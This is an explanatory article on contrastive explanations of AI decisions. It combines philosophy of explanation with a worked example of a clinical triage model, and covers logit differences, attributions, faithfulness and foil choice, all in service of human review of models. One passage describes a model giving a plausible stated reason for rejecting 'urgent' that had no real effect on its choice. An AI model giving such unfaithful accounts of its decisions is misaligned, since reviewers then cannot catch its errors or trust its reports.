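# Contrastive explanations of AI decisions: why a model chose one answer rather than another

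## What a contrastive explanation is and what a reviewer wants from it

A contrastive explanation of an AI decision gives the reason a model produced one output rather than a particular alternative. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*, and researchers on explainable AI have kept his terms. Much of their interest in the subject goes back to Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of philosophy and psychology. It argued that people who ask why something happened generally want to know why it happened rather than something else. The alternative is usually something they had expected, and they often leave it unstated.

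The right answer depends on the foil. When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton replied, "because that's where the money is". As the psychologists Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) observe in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, his answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places. The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone.

### One letter and five possible replies

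In an invented example, a hospital's rheumatology department, which treats joint diseases, uses a language model to sort letters from family doctors under three labels: "routine", "urgent", and "refer" for letters that belong with another department. One letter describes a woman of 44 who has had swelling in the joints of both hands for eight weeks. She is stiff for an hour each morning, her blood tests were normal, and her doctor asks for an appointment "when convenient". The model gives "routine" a probability of 0.52, "urgent" 0.45 and "refer" 0.03, so it labels the letter "routine". The *reviewer*, the person who must decide whether to accept the model's output, suspects early inflammatory arthritis and asks why the model chose "routine" rather than "urgent".

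The case is close to real work. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* compares 23 language models on sorting referral letters, and notes that delay in assessing early inflammatory arthritis is associated with worse joint outcomes later. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had models sort patients' own messages into four levels of urgency. The model that drafted their labels returned a label, its confidence and its reasoning, but the output had no field for its second choice.

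The most common reply to the reviewer's question is a *feature attribution*, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to an output. In this letter, the words "joints of both hands" might score highest for the output "routine", with lower scores for the normal blood tests and "when convenient".

A variant scores each part by how much more it contributed to "routine" than to "urgent". The made-up scores below show what changes. They add up exactly to the model's raw score for each label, but real attributions often don't.

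| Part of the letter | Score for "routine" | Score for "urgent" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "joints of both hands" | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| "stiff for an hour each morning" | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.60 |
| "blood tests were normal" | 0.60 | 0.16 | +0.44 |
| "when convenient" | 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.30 |
| Total | 3.00 | 2.86 | +0.14 |

The swollen joints had the highest score, but they drop out of the contrastive explanation because they counted just as much towards "urgent". They explain why the letter stays in the department. Yin and Neubig (2022) give a similar example in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, where a model completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution usually puts most weight on the word just before the completion. When the attribution is of the difference between "barking" and "crying", most of the weight goes to "dog".

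A *counterfactual explanation* instead gives the reviewer a changed input, usually as close as possible to the original, for which the model would have given a different output. Here it could be the same letter without "when convenient". Deleting that phrase leaves "urgent" ahead by 2.66 to 2.50 on the scores above.

Or someone could ask the model, which might write that it ruled out "urgent" because the letter mentions no loss of function. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, studies rejections in which a model names something that the losing option lacks. He treats each one as a claim that can be tested by supplying what was missing, asking again, and checking whether the model's choice changes.

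Finally, the *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. For this letter, it might discuss the symptoms and the blood tests, then conclude "routine" without mentioning "urgent".

### How close "urgent" came

A model of this kind first gives each option a raw score, called a *logit*, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

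Let the logits be 3.00 for "routine", 2.86 for "urgent" and 0.15 for "refer". Raising e to these powers gives 20.09, 17.46 and 1.16, which sum to 38.71. Dividing by that sum gives 0.52, 0.45 and 0.03. (None of these is the chance that the patient needs an urgent appointment. They describe the model's output, and the model may be badly wrong about the patient.)

Now divide the probability of "routine" by that of "urgent". Both have 38.71 underneath, so it cancels, and what remains is e to the power of 3.00 divided by e to the power of 2.86. Taking natural logarithms:

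ln(0.52 / 0.45) = 3.00 − 2.86 ≈ 0.14

This is the *logit difference*, the fact's logit minus the foil's, and it equals the logarithm of the odds between them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) shows the same cancellation for any two tokens, the units of text a language model chooses among at each step. A logit difference of zero means a tie. At 0.14, "routine" leads narrowly, by odds of 52 to 45.

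The difference between the logits of "routine" and "urgent" does not depend on the logit of "refer". If the logit of "refer" rises from 0.15 to 2.00, the probabilities of "routine" and "urgent" fall to 0.45 and 0.39, but the difference between their logits remains 0.14. The difference also stays the same when anything, such as an internal part of the model, raises both logits equally. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the logit difference when tracing an answer to a model's internal parts.

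The fact's own probability is a poor guide to how close the alternative came. If "urgent" and "refer" had split the remaining 0.48 equally, "routine" would still have had a probability of 0.52, but its logit lead over "urgent" would have been 0.77 instead of 0.14. A reviewer needs both the fact's probability and the logit difference, because the difference alone can also mislead. It is also 0.14 between two options with probabilities of 0.0052 and 0.0045, neither of which the model is likely to choose.

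### The runner-up, the difference and the changed letter

Reporting that "urgent" came second with a probability of 0.45 only names the runner-up. This may be a useful warning, and it takes no extra work if the model outputs probabilities, but it doesn't explain why the model chose its answer over "urgent". People sometimes still call it a contrastive explanation.

A contrastive explanation proper gives what made the difference between the two outputs and leaves out what they share. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants to know why one animal is a cat and another a dog. Saying that the cat cannot fly doesn't help, because dogs can't fly either, though it would help to tell either animal from a crow. Likewise, the swollen joints in the letter don't explain why the model chose one output over the other. *Contrastive Explanations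 for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea inside the model, keeping only the components of its internal representation that distinguish the fact from the foil.

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. Foils are easily confused with counterfactuals because a foil also did not happen, and some writers call it "the counterfactual case". Miller distinguishes a foil, which is a different outcome, from a counterfactual, which concerns a cause that might have been absent. The label "urgent" is therefore a foil, and the letter without "when convenient" is a counterfactual.

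*Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) notes that writers often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations. Geibinger and colleagues report that in logic-based research on classifiers, "contrastive explanation" is an established name for a minimal set of input features whose change alters the decision. Other researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Anyone commissioning a contrastive explanation should therefore ask the supplier which kind they mean.

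Confusing contrastive and counterfactual explanations does little harm when there are only two possible outputs. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, note that the distinction blurs in that case and is clear with more classes. Suppose the department used only "routine" and "urgent". The output would then depend on a single number, the logit difference, with "routine" above zero and "urgent" below it. Whatever kept this number above zero would answer the reviewer's question, and any edit that took it below zero would be a counterfactual.

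Even then the match is imperfect. Deleting "when convenient" from the letter is enough to change the model's answer, but the reviewer could not learn from that edit alone that the normal blood tests contributed more to "routine" (0.44) than the courtesy phrase did (0.30), or that the morning stiffness counted against "routine".

With three labels, the two kinds of explanation can differ. Suppose a sentence is added to the letter saying that a neurologist is already treating the patient for numbness in her hands, and that this raises the logit of "refer" to 3.20 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The output changes to "refer", so the edit answers the question "what would have made this letter something other than routine?" It doesn't explain why the model preferred "routine" to "urgent", since the difference between those two logits is still 0.14.

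A search for counterfactuals can require the changed letter to be labelled "urgent". But "urgent" then has to score higher than every other label, so the edit may also have to lower the score for "refer", which wasn't part of the question. A language model choosing its next word has tens of thousands of options, so there are far more irrelevant words that an edit could produce.

### A true account and a useful one

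People tend to ask why when they expected something else, and the foil they name shows which part of the model's behaviour they do not understand. The reviewer's question is therefore partly an objection, in this case that the letter looked urgent. A *one-sided explanation* (Buçinca and colleagues write "unilateral") supports the model's output without comparing it with an alternative, so it does not answer the objection. Two complete explanations, one for each label, do not fully answer it either, because the reviewer must still work out where they differ. Miller complained that most earlier AI research on contrastive questions did not identify this difference.

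An explanation can answer the right question and still be false. The model's stated reason for ruling out "urgent" is that the letter mentions no loss of function, which a doctor would find respectable. But if we add a sentence saying that the patient can no longer hold a cup, and the model still answers "routine", the stated reason seems to have had no effect on the answer. On the scores in the table, the normal blood tests and a polite phrase together put "routine" ahead.

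This statement lacks what researchers call *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reports what determined the model's output. It does have *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with setting out the distinction in 2020. Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people, but faithfulness is harder. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions.

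Faithfulness is also separate from whether the model is right. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can make a wrong prediction and still give a faithful account of how it got there. This combination may be the most valuable one for a reviewer. A reviewer who learns that "when convenient" helped keep a possible case of arthritis off the urgent pile has an excellent reason to overrule the model. A plausible but unfaithful account of the same decision would hide that reason.

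The danger on the human side is *overreliance*, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Overreliance is a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that it is typically unintentional. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) also describe the opposite failing, under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Both matter in judging an explanation, because a display that merely made reviewers suspicious of every letter would lead them to catch more of the model's mistakes but also to overturn many of its correct decisions.

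We can therefore ask two things about any contrastive explanation: whether it is true of the model, meaning that the things it cites did put the fact ahead of the foil, and whether it helps a reviewer notice that the model is wrong. An explanation may do one without the other. A true explanation may be too complicated for a busy doctor to use, and a false one may, by luck, send her back to the line about morning stiffness.

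## What makes a good answer to "why this rather than that?"

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, held that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that three things determine which question someone is asking. The *topic* is the fact to be explained. The *contrast class* is the set of possibilities the questioner has in mind, made up of the fact and its foils. The *relevance relation* specifies what kind of reason the questioner wants.

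In his question "Why is this conductor warped?", the foil might be that a different conductor warped, or that this one kept its shape. Even when the foil is settled, one engineer may want to know which events led to the warping, while a colleague who already knows that may want to know which standing conditions let those events cause it, such as a strong magnetic field.

Van Fraassen judged an answer by how far it *favours* the fact over the foils, which it can do without making the fact more probable. Suppose ten outcomes, including the fact, have a probability of 0.099 each, and 990 others share the small remainder. A good answer might lower the fact's probability to 0.090 and still leave it far ahead of every other outcome. The relevant quantity is the odds of the fact against the foils, which the logit difference also measures.

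A better answer can also make an earlier one irrelevant. In van Fraassen's example, a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, so Janet's sex seems to explain her rejection. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women apply more often to the departments that reject most people. Once we know that Janet applied to study history, her sex no longer helps explain why she was rejected.

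The relevance relation is the weak point of the theory. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen put no limits on it, so "astral influence" could explain the moment of a person's death by the positions of the planets. He could reply that current science rules this out. But then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the theory comes close to the claim that an explanation is scientific whenever it uses accepted science. James Woodward gives context a smaller role. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), he lets it fix only the contrast class, and once that is fixed, the quality of an explanation doesn't depend on who is asking. This suits the reviewer of an AI system rather well, because she chooses the foil but her preferences don't affect whether the answer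 is true.

Alan Garfinkel argued for contrasts at about the same time, using Willie Sutton's reply about the banks. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) retells the case with a priest as the questioner. Garfinkel concluded that we always explain a state of affairs "together with a definite space of alternatives to it". Sutton and the priest had different alternatives in mind.

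People do seem to explain things this way. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) calls this perhaps the most important finding of his earlier review of more than 250 papers. He adds that a foil reveals what the questioner expected and makes the answer easier to give, because the explainer needs only the causes that bear on the contrast. Philosophers have proposed several rules for picking out those causes.

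### The cigarette and the oxygen

Suppose a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen, dry hay and the absence of sprinklers, but most people would name only the cigarette as the cause. Germund Hesslow, whose work in the 1980s Miller summarises, explained that this is because we are comparing this barn with ordinary barns, which also have oxygen and dry hay.

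Hesslow turned this into two conditions. A cause adequately explains why one object has some property, in contrast to a reference class of other objects, if:

1. the other objects would also have had the property if the cause had been present in them; and
2. this object would not have had the property if the cause had been absent.

The cigarette meets both conditions. Another barn would also burn if someone dropped a cigarette in its hay, and this barn would not have burned without the cigarette. Oxygen meets the second condition, since the barn could not have burned without it, but fails the first, because the other barns are full of oxygen and did not burn.

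The answer changes if we use a different reference class. Suppose we compare the barn with a neighbouring barn where someone also dropped a cigarette but sprinklers put out the fire. The cigarette now fails the first condition, while the missing sprinklers meet both.

### Two invitations

Hesslow compared objects with each other, while David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, compared what happened with what might have happened instead. Lewis's rule is that we explain why P rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. For example, he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. The invitation would presumably have played no part in a visit to Oxford. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy, cool weather and plenty of trains was also a cause of his visit,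 but it would equally have been a cause of his going to any of the others, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than to one of them.

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, found a simple case in which Lewis's condition fails. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would then clearly not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Yet it would still meet the condition, because it was a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, which the Oxford invitation would have caused instead.

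Restating the rule in terms of kinds of cause does not repair it. The explanation would then have to be a cause of P of a kind that would not have contributed to Q. This correctly excludes the Monash invitation when both universities invite Lewis, but it also excludes it when only Monash does, and in that case the invitation is obviously the explanation. The revised rule excludes it because, if Lewis goes only where he is invited, a visit to Oxford would also have needed an invitation.

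### Smith, Jones and the missing cause

Lipton's own proposal, the *Difference Condition*, is that we explain why P rather than Q by citing a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event from the actual history of not-Q. He modelled it on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't and looks for what only the first case has.

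His standard example is paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop. Smith has paresis and Jones does not. P is Smith getting the disease, Q is Jones getting it, and not-Q is Jones not getting it. Untreated syphilis was a cause of Smith's paresis. The corresponding event would be syphilis in Jones, who never had it. So Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis.

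If Jones had syphilis too, the explanation fails the Difference Condition, as it should. It wrongly passes Lewis's rule, because Smith's syphilis could never have caused paresis in Jones. Under the Difference Condition, the invitation from Monash explains the visit only if Oxford sent none, which is also the right result.

The example also illustrates that a contrastive explanation can be perfectly good without showing that the fact was likely. Only a minority of people with advanced syphilis develop paresis, as Sober mentions in a note in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*.

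Smith and Jones could both have had paresis, so this contrast is *compatible*. The triage model from the previous section gives each letter a single label, so "routine" and "urgent" are *incompatible*. Lipton thought that a compatible foil usually stands in for an incompatible one. On his view, we want to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed well, but that question is too vague by itself because there are so many ways to stay well. Mentioning Jones narrows it. We hold Smith's past fixed wherever it resembles Jones's and ask what would have differed in the rest. We can do this without already knowing all the resemblances.

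Lipton's example of a famine in India shows that the explanation depends on the comparison. The drought explains why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, when the government's food reserves were just as low. The low reserves explain why India had a famine when other countries with the same drought did not.

Petri Ylikoski argued that compatible and incompatible contrasts belong to different questions. With an incompatible contrast, we compare the actual outcome of a process with an imagined outcome of the same process. With a compatible contrast, we compare the actual outcomes of two processes. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, similarly treats the case of Smith and Jones as two parallel explanations, which apply the same generalisation about syphilis once to each man. To explain why an AI model labelled one letter "routine" and another "urgent", we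 can examine two decisions it actually made, but to explain why it labelled a single letter "routine" rather than "urgent", we have to work out what would have led the model to label it "urgent".

### What Lipton left open

Lipton considered the Difference Condition unfinished because he could not define which absent event "corresponds" to the cause. For example, Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that absence does not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton wrote that it is usually clear which absence matters, but he wanted a principle for identifying it and did not have one.

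In some cases, there is no second history in which to look for the missing cause. For example, a rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is only one thermometer and no actual case of falling mercury to compare it with. Likewise, when a model labels a single letter, there is no second case in which it gave the other label.

He also noted that two cases seldom differ in just one way, and that the differences may work against each other. The scores in the previous section show why this is a problem. The normal blood tests favoured "routine" over "urgent" by 0.44 and the phrase "when convenient" favoured it by 0.30, while the morning stiffness favoured "urgent" by 0.60. If either of the first two had been absent, the model would have answered "urgent". The Difference Condition does not settle whether the explanation should cite the blood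 tests, the phrase or both, or whether it should mention the stiffness, which had a large effect in the other direction. A reviewer would probably want to know about the stiffness, because it shows that the worrying symptom did affect the model's scores but was outweighed.

Sober adds cases where a single cause is enough to explain the contrast. If a coin lands heads rather than tails because it is heavily biased, the bias explains both why it landed heads and why it did not land tails, without anything being missing from one of two histories. He proposes that a cause explains why P rather than Q if it brought about both P and the absence of Q, and made P more probable than Q. Drawing at random from an urn with 20 per cent green balls and 80 per cent red ones can explain why someone drew a green ball rather than a purple one, but not why they drew a green ball rather than a red one.

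This matters for language models, which often pick their output at random according to the probabilities they have computed. Suppose the triage model worked that way and returned "urgent" for our letter, at 0.45, although "routine" had 0.52. On Sober's account, the letter and the model's scores would explain why it answered "urgent" rather than "refer", which had only 0.03, but not why it answered "urgent" rather than "routine". That result would be due to chance, and any account that gave another reason for it would be inventing one.

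### Is it just "why P and not Q?"

Some philosophers deny that contrastive questions are special. Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" means "Why P and not Q?" On this view, explaining why P happened and why Q did not fully answers the question. If P made Q impossible, the second explanation is trivial.

But this removes the foil from the question. Shan points out in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* that when P and Q exclude each other, "P and not Q" is logically equivalent to P. If the triage model answers "routine", it does not answer "urgent" or "refer". So "why routine rather than urgent?" and "why routine rather than refer?" would both mean "why routine?", and one answer would serve for all three. Lipton's counterexample is a race at high altitude. The altitude may explain why Johnson beat Christie, if Johnson runs well in thin air and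 Christie does not, but it does not explain why Johnson beat Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist.

Lipton also argued that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone. One evening he went to see *Jumpers*, a contemporary play, when he could have seen *Candide*. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to *Jumpers* at all, because it doesn't explain why he didn't stay at home. If he is right, explaining why P rather than Q cannot consist of explaining P and then adding something.

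John Carroll, who sided with Temple, replied that the preference does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers has a good counterexample, in which a man repeatedly sticks a knife into his hand and, when asked why, says that putting the hand in a fire would hurt even more. His answer may explain why he chose the knife rather than the fire, but it hardly seems to explain why he was stabbing himself.

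Christopher Hitchcock defended part of the opposing view by treating the contrast as an assumption. He proposed that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P while assuming that either P or Q would happen. Lipton's taste in plays is then enough to explain why he went to one play rather than the other, since we may assume that he was going to one of the two.

Gijsbers uses this to reconcile the competing views. A full explanation of P would list everything that made a difference to it, and a contrastive explanation is the part of that list that made the difference between P and Q. Nobody gives the full list. If a colleague falls past an office window, it would include his jump from the roof, his state of mind, his distrust of doctors and so on without end. Shan doubts that the distinction between full and contrastive explanations means much if nobody gives full ones. That is a fair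 objection to the philosophical theory, but it hardly affects the use of partial lists as explanations.

Lipton uses a faulty car to show why contrastive explanations are useful. Someone whose car is belching black smoke would gain little from a complete explanation of the smoke, because many of its causes also keep the engine running, and removing the wrong one would stop the car from starting. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally identifies the fault. An engineer can record every number a neural network computes on the way to an output, but a reviewer given the whole record would be in much the same position as the car owner given a complete explanation.

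### Miller's version for AI systems

Miller translated the Difference Condition into *structural causal models*, in which an equation determines each variable's value from other variables. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had already used such models to define a cause. Roughly, the values of a set of variables are a cause of an event if changing them, perhaps while holding certain other variables fixed, would have prevented the event, and if this isn't true of any smaller set.

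A *contrastive cause* is a pair. Write X for a set of variables, x for the values they actually have and y for other values they might have had. The pair (X = x, X = y) is a contrastive cause of P rather than Q if:

1. X = x is at least part of a cause of P in the actual situation;
2. Q is false in that situation;
3. in some hypothetical situation that the model allows, X = y is at least part of a cause of Q;
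4. the two halves of the pair have no values in common; and
5. no larger set of variables meets the other four conditions.

The fourth condition is Lipton's difference. Miller illustrates the definition with a toy program that identifies small creatures by five features. The program labels a picture "bee", and someone asks why the label wasn't "fly".

| Feature | Bee | Fly | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
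| Legs | 6 | 6 | No |
| Stinger | Yes | No | Yes |
| Eyes | 5 | 5 | No |
| Compound eyes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wings | 4 | 2 | Yes |

The six legs helped cause the answer "bee", because with eight the program would have given a different answer. But they don't explain why it said "bee" rather than "fly", because a fly also has six legs. The explanation is that the picture shows a stinger and four wings, while a fly has two wings and no stinger. Someone who knew only the number of wings could still give a satisfactory answer, even though they couldn't fully explain why the program said "bee". Miller takes this as more evidence against Temple.

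This setting makes two of Lipton's problems manageable. The event that "corresponds" to a cause is the same variable with a different value, and the hypothetical situation in the third condition replaces the missing second history. The problem of several differences remains. Miller lists the stinger and the wings in his answer without saying which mattered more, and a table of features has no weights for comparing them.

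Miller concedes that nobody can prove such a definition correct. But he proves that changing all the cited features to the foil's values changes the output from the fact to the foil, which is close to the property Hesslow wanted. This gives us a way to check an explanation. If we remove the bee's stinger and two of its wings, the program outputs "fly", but if we remove only the stinger, it outputs "unknown" because no creature in its table has that combination of features.

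The variables here describe the program. A real bee's genes make it a bee and also produce its wings and stinger, but in the program the wings and stinger cause the label. An explanation of the label should follow the program even where the program reverses biological cause and effect. Someone must also choose the variables first, which is a harder requirement to meet. This is easy with five named features, but a letter from a family doctor isn't already divided into variables, and the numbers inside a language model have no agreed names.

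Miller distinguishes a contrastive cause from a contrastive explanation, which leaves out what the questioner already knows. He also follows Ylikoski in separating two questions. "Why P rather than Q?" compares an output with one that did not occur. "Why P now but Q then?", which he calls a bi-factual question, compares two outputs that both occurred. The inputs may differ, as when a reviewer asks why the model labelled this letter "routine" but a very similar one last week "urgent", or the model may differ, as when an updated version gives the same letter a new label. The definition is simpler for bi-factual questions because nobody has to construct a hypothetical situation.

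Some users want this second kind of answer. Miller cites a 2019 study in which some clinicians using an AI diagnostic tool in intensive care wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. He knew of no research in explainable AI that addressed such questions.

Miller's broader complaint was that AI methods that address "why not Q?" neglect the difference between fact and foil. Most of them, he wrote, produce a counterfactual and make no explicit use of the difference. Others give two full explanations, which for the picture of the bee would mean two lists of five features each, with three features appearing in both. He wrote that such researchers "consider contrastive questions but not contrastive explanations". Miller last revised the paper in 2020, and the complaint is less true now that Jacovi and colleagues, and Yin and Neubig, have built methods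 that compute the difference.

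## Choosing the alternative and finding what the model nearly chose

Miller's definition takes the foil as given, but in practice someone has to choose it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) warns that this choice is not trivial, since even researchers who study human explanations still debate it.

A foil can be the model's runner-up, the answer the reviewer expected, the answer that later proved correct, or the answer that a standard such as a clinical guideline recommends.

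### Where to get a foil

The runner-up is usually the easiest alternative to obtain, since it needs no human judgement and a system can show it with every output. For the rheumatology letter it is "urgent", at 0.45. It shows the reviewer which other output the model could easily have given, but she may care about a different one. If "refer" had come second, an explanation of why the model chose "routine" rather than "refer" would not address her worry about arthritis. The fact and the runner-up can also both be wrong, and a display that compares two wrong answers may suggest that one of them must be right.

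The answer the reviewer expected is closer to her question. A clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of AI risk prediction in HIV care, would open an explanation if the system rated a patient as high risk but the clinician thought the risk was moderate or low, and probably wouldn't if the two ratings matched. A system can ask for the reviewer's own decision first and use that as the foil. Buçinca and colleagues also tried predicting the decision from a model of human choices.

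The model may never have come close to giving the expected answer. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reports Lipton's view that a sensible contrast needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories. If "urgent" had a probability of 0.0001, a display that listed two or three small differences would make the decision look much closer than it was.

The correct answer is normally known only afterwards, so as a foil it suits people who investigate failures. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) subtracts the logit of the correct answer's strongest rival from the logit of the correct answer. When the result is negative, the model outputs something else, even if researchers can read the correct answer from its internal state. But this foil can be unfair to the model. If a later scan showed that our patient had arthritis, "why not urgent?" would partly be a question about evidence missing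 from the letter.

A guideline gives every reviewer the same foil, and a hospital can ask for an explanation whenever the model departs from it. Clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* wanted AI to confirm decisions that guidelines already settled, not to give them new information about those decisions. But guidelines are generic, and experts update them infrequently. *Position* (2026), a critique of how medical AI treats patient outcomes, describes a patient in a prescribing cascade, in which doctors mistake one drug's side effect for a new illness and prescribe another drug to treat it. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, followed the guidelines and raised the patient's dose of the diuretic furosemide when it should have lowered it. A hospital using the guideline as the foil would have asked for an explanation if the tool had correctly lowered the dose.

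For a reviewer at work, the right foil is usually the answer she expected. If the system doesn't know what she expected, the runner-up is a reasonable substitute. Either way, the display should report how close the model came to choosing the foil.

### Guessing the foil from the question

When a reviewer types "why routine?", the system has to infer the foil. Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people do this. They divided 200 people into four groups, which read the same 15 short stories, three versions of each of five scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three alternatives the questioner had in mind. A second group, who did not know what Sally had done, chose what could happen next. The other two groups knew what she had done. One chose the alternative closest to what happened, and the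 other chose the one that could have happened instead.

The last of these judgements predicted the foil best. Across the 45 alternatives, the share of people who chose each one as the foil had a correlation of 0.82 with the share who thought it could have happened instead, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand.

In one version of the window story, the choice of foil depends on hindsight. Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window, so a reader might at first expect Frank to act. Once the reader learns that Sally acted, the natural foil is that she could have turned on the air conditioning.

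The researchers then gave the task to four language models and sampled 50 answers per story from each. Llama-3.1-70B's most common foil matched the people's in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, matched in 6 and 5, while random guessing among the three options would match in about 5. The models also judged what could happen, what was closest and what could have happened instead, but none of these judgements predicted their choice of foil better than assuming all three options were equally likely.

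Newer models may do better, and the stories were about human actions and came with ready-made options. Still, there is no need to guess the foil when a reviewer can state it, as the researchers recommend for chatbots. In the triage system, she could click the label she expected.

### Reading the model's other answers

Finding the runner-up, or learning how close any other foil came, requires getting the alternatives out of the model. There are three common ways to do this.

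| Method | Access needed | Cost for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top next-token probabilities | Probabilities for the tokens the model generates | Almost nothing beyond the answer itself |
| Score whole candidate answers | Probabilities for text the user supplies, plus a list of candidates | One run of the model over each candidate |
| Sample answers and group them by meaning | Text output only | Dozens of full answers, plus the grouping |

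The first method works well when the model must answer with a single letter or label. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reads the probabilities of the option letters and rescales them to sum to 1. For example, if A has 0.30, B has 0.20 and the rest goes to spaces, punctuation and words that begin a sentence, A's rescaled probability is 0.60. Rescaling keeps the odds of A to B at 3 to 2, so the logit difference does not change.

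Limited access to token probabilities is a common obstacle. According to *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), programming interfaces in OpenAI's style return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, by default 20 at most. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) notes that a commercial service may not return any. If a foil is missing from the list, its probability is no higher than the lowest one shown, which limits how close the model could have come to choosing it.

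Letting a model word its answer freely causes a worse problem. Suppose someone asks a model whether a patient needs an early appointment, and the probabilities for its first token are "Yes" 0.40, "No" 0.35, "Nope" 0.10 and "Not" 0.05, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. A system that always takes the most likely token will answer "Yes". The lead of "Yes" over "No" is ln(0.40 / 0.35), or about 0.13.

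But "No", "Nope" and "Not" all mean no, and their probabilities add up to 0.50. Grouped by meaning, no is ahead of yes by ln(0.50 / 0.40), or about 0.22, and a system that sampled tokens from these probabilities would say yes less often than no. This assumes that "Not" begins an answer like "Not at all". If it begins "Not necessarily", no still leads, with 0.45. A reviewer who saw only the top two tokens would think the model narrowly preferred yes.

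*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect. Its example was "computer" and "PC", which take probability from each other although they mean the same thing. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a quick test for it. If the total probability of everything outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two, other wordings cannot change the winner. Here the gap between "Yes" and "No" is 0.05 and everything else totals 0.25, so other wordings could change the winner.

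A reviewer can compare answers longer than one token by scoring each candidate as a whole. The model reads the question followed by the candidate, and the reviewer multiplies the probabilities the model gives to the candidate's tokens. This works for any foil, however unlikely, but it penalises long answers, since four tokens with a probability of 0.8 each score only 0.41. It also misses any wording that is not on the list of candidates.

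Holtzman and colleagues tried to pick the right answer more often by adjusting each answer's score for how likely that answer was in that kind of task without the particular question. This adjustment can make an explanation misleading, because the answer with the highest adjusted score may not be the one the model would have written.

The third method needs no probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers to each question and, for free-text answers, had a second language model group those that meant the same. "Paris" and "It's Paris" then count as one answer, and the share of samples in each group estimates that answer's probability. They sampled at a *temperature* of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature would favour the leading answer and make the foil seem less likely than it is.

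Fifty samples are enough to find a strong alternative but not to measure a narrow lead. With true probabilities of 0.52 and 0.45, the standard error of the difference between the two sampled shares is about 0.14, twice the difference itself. It would take almost 800 samples to reduce the standard error to half the difference. "Refer", with a probability of 0.03, would be missing from about one in five sets of 50 samples.

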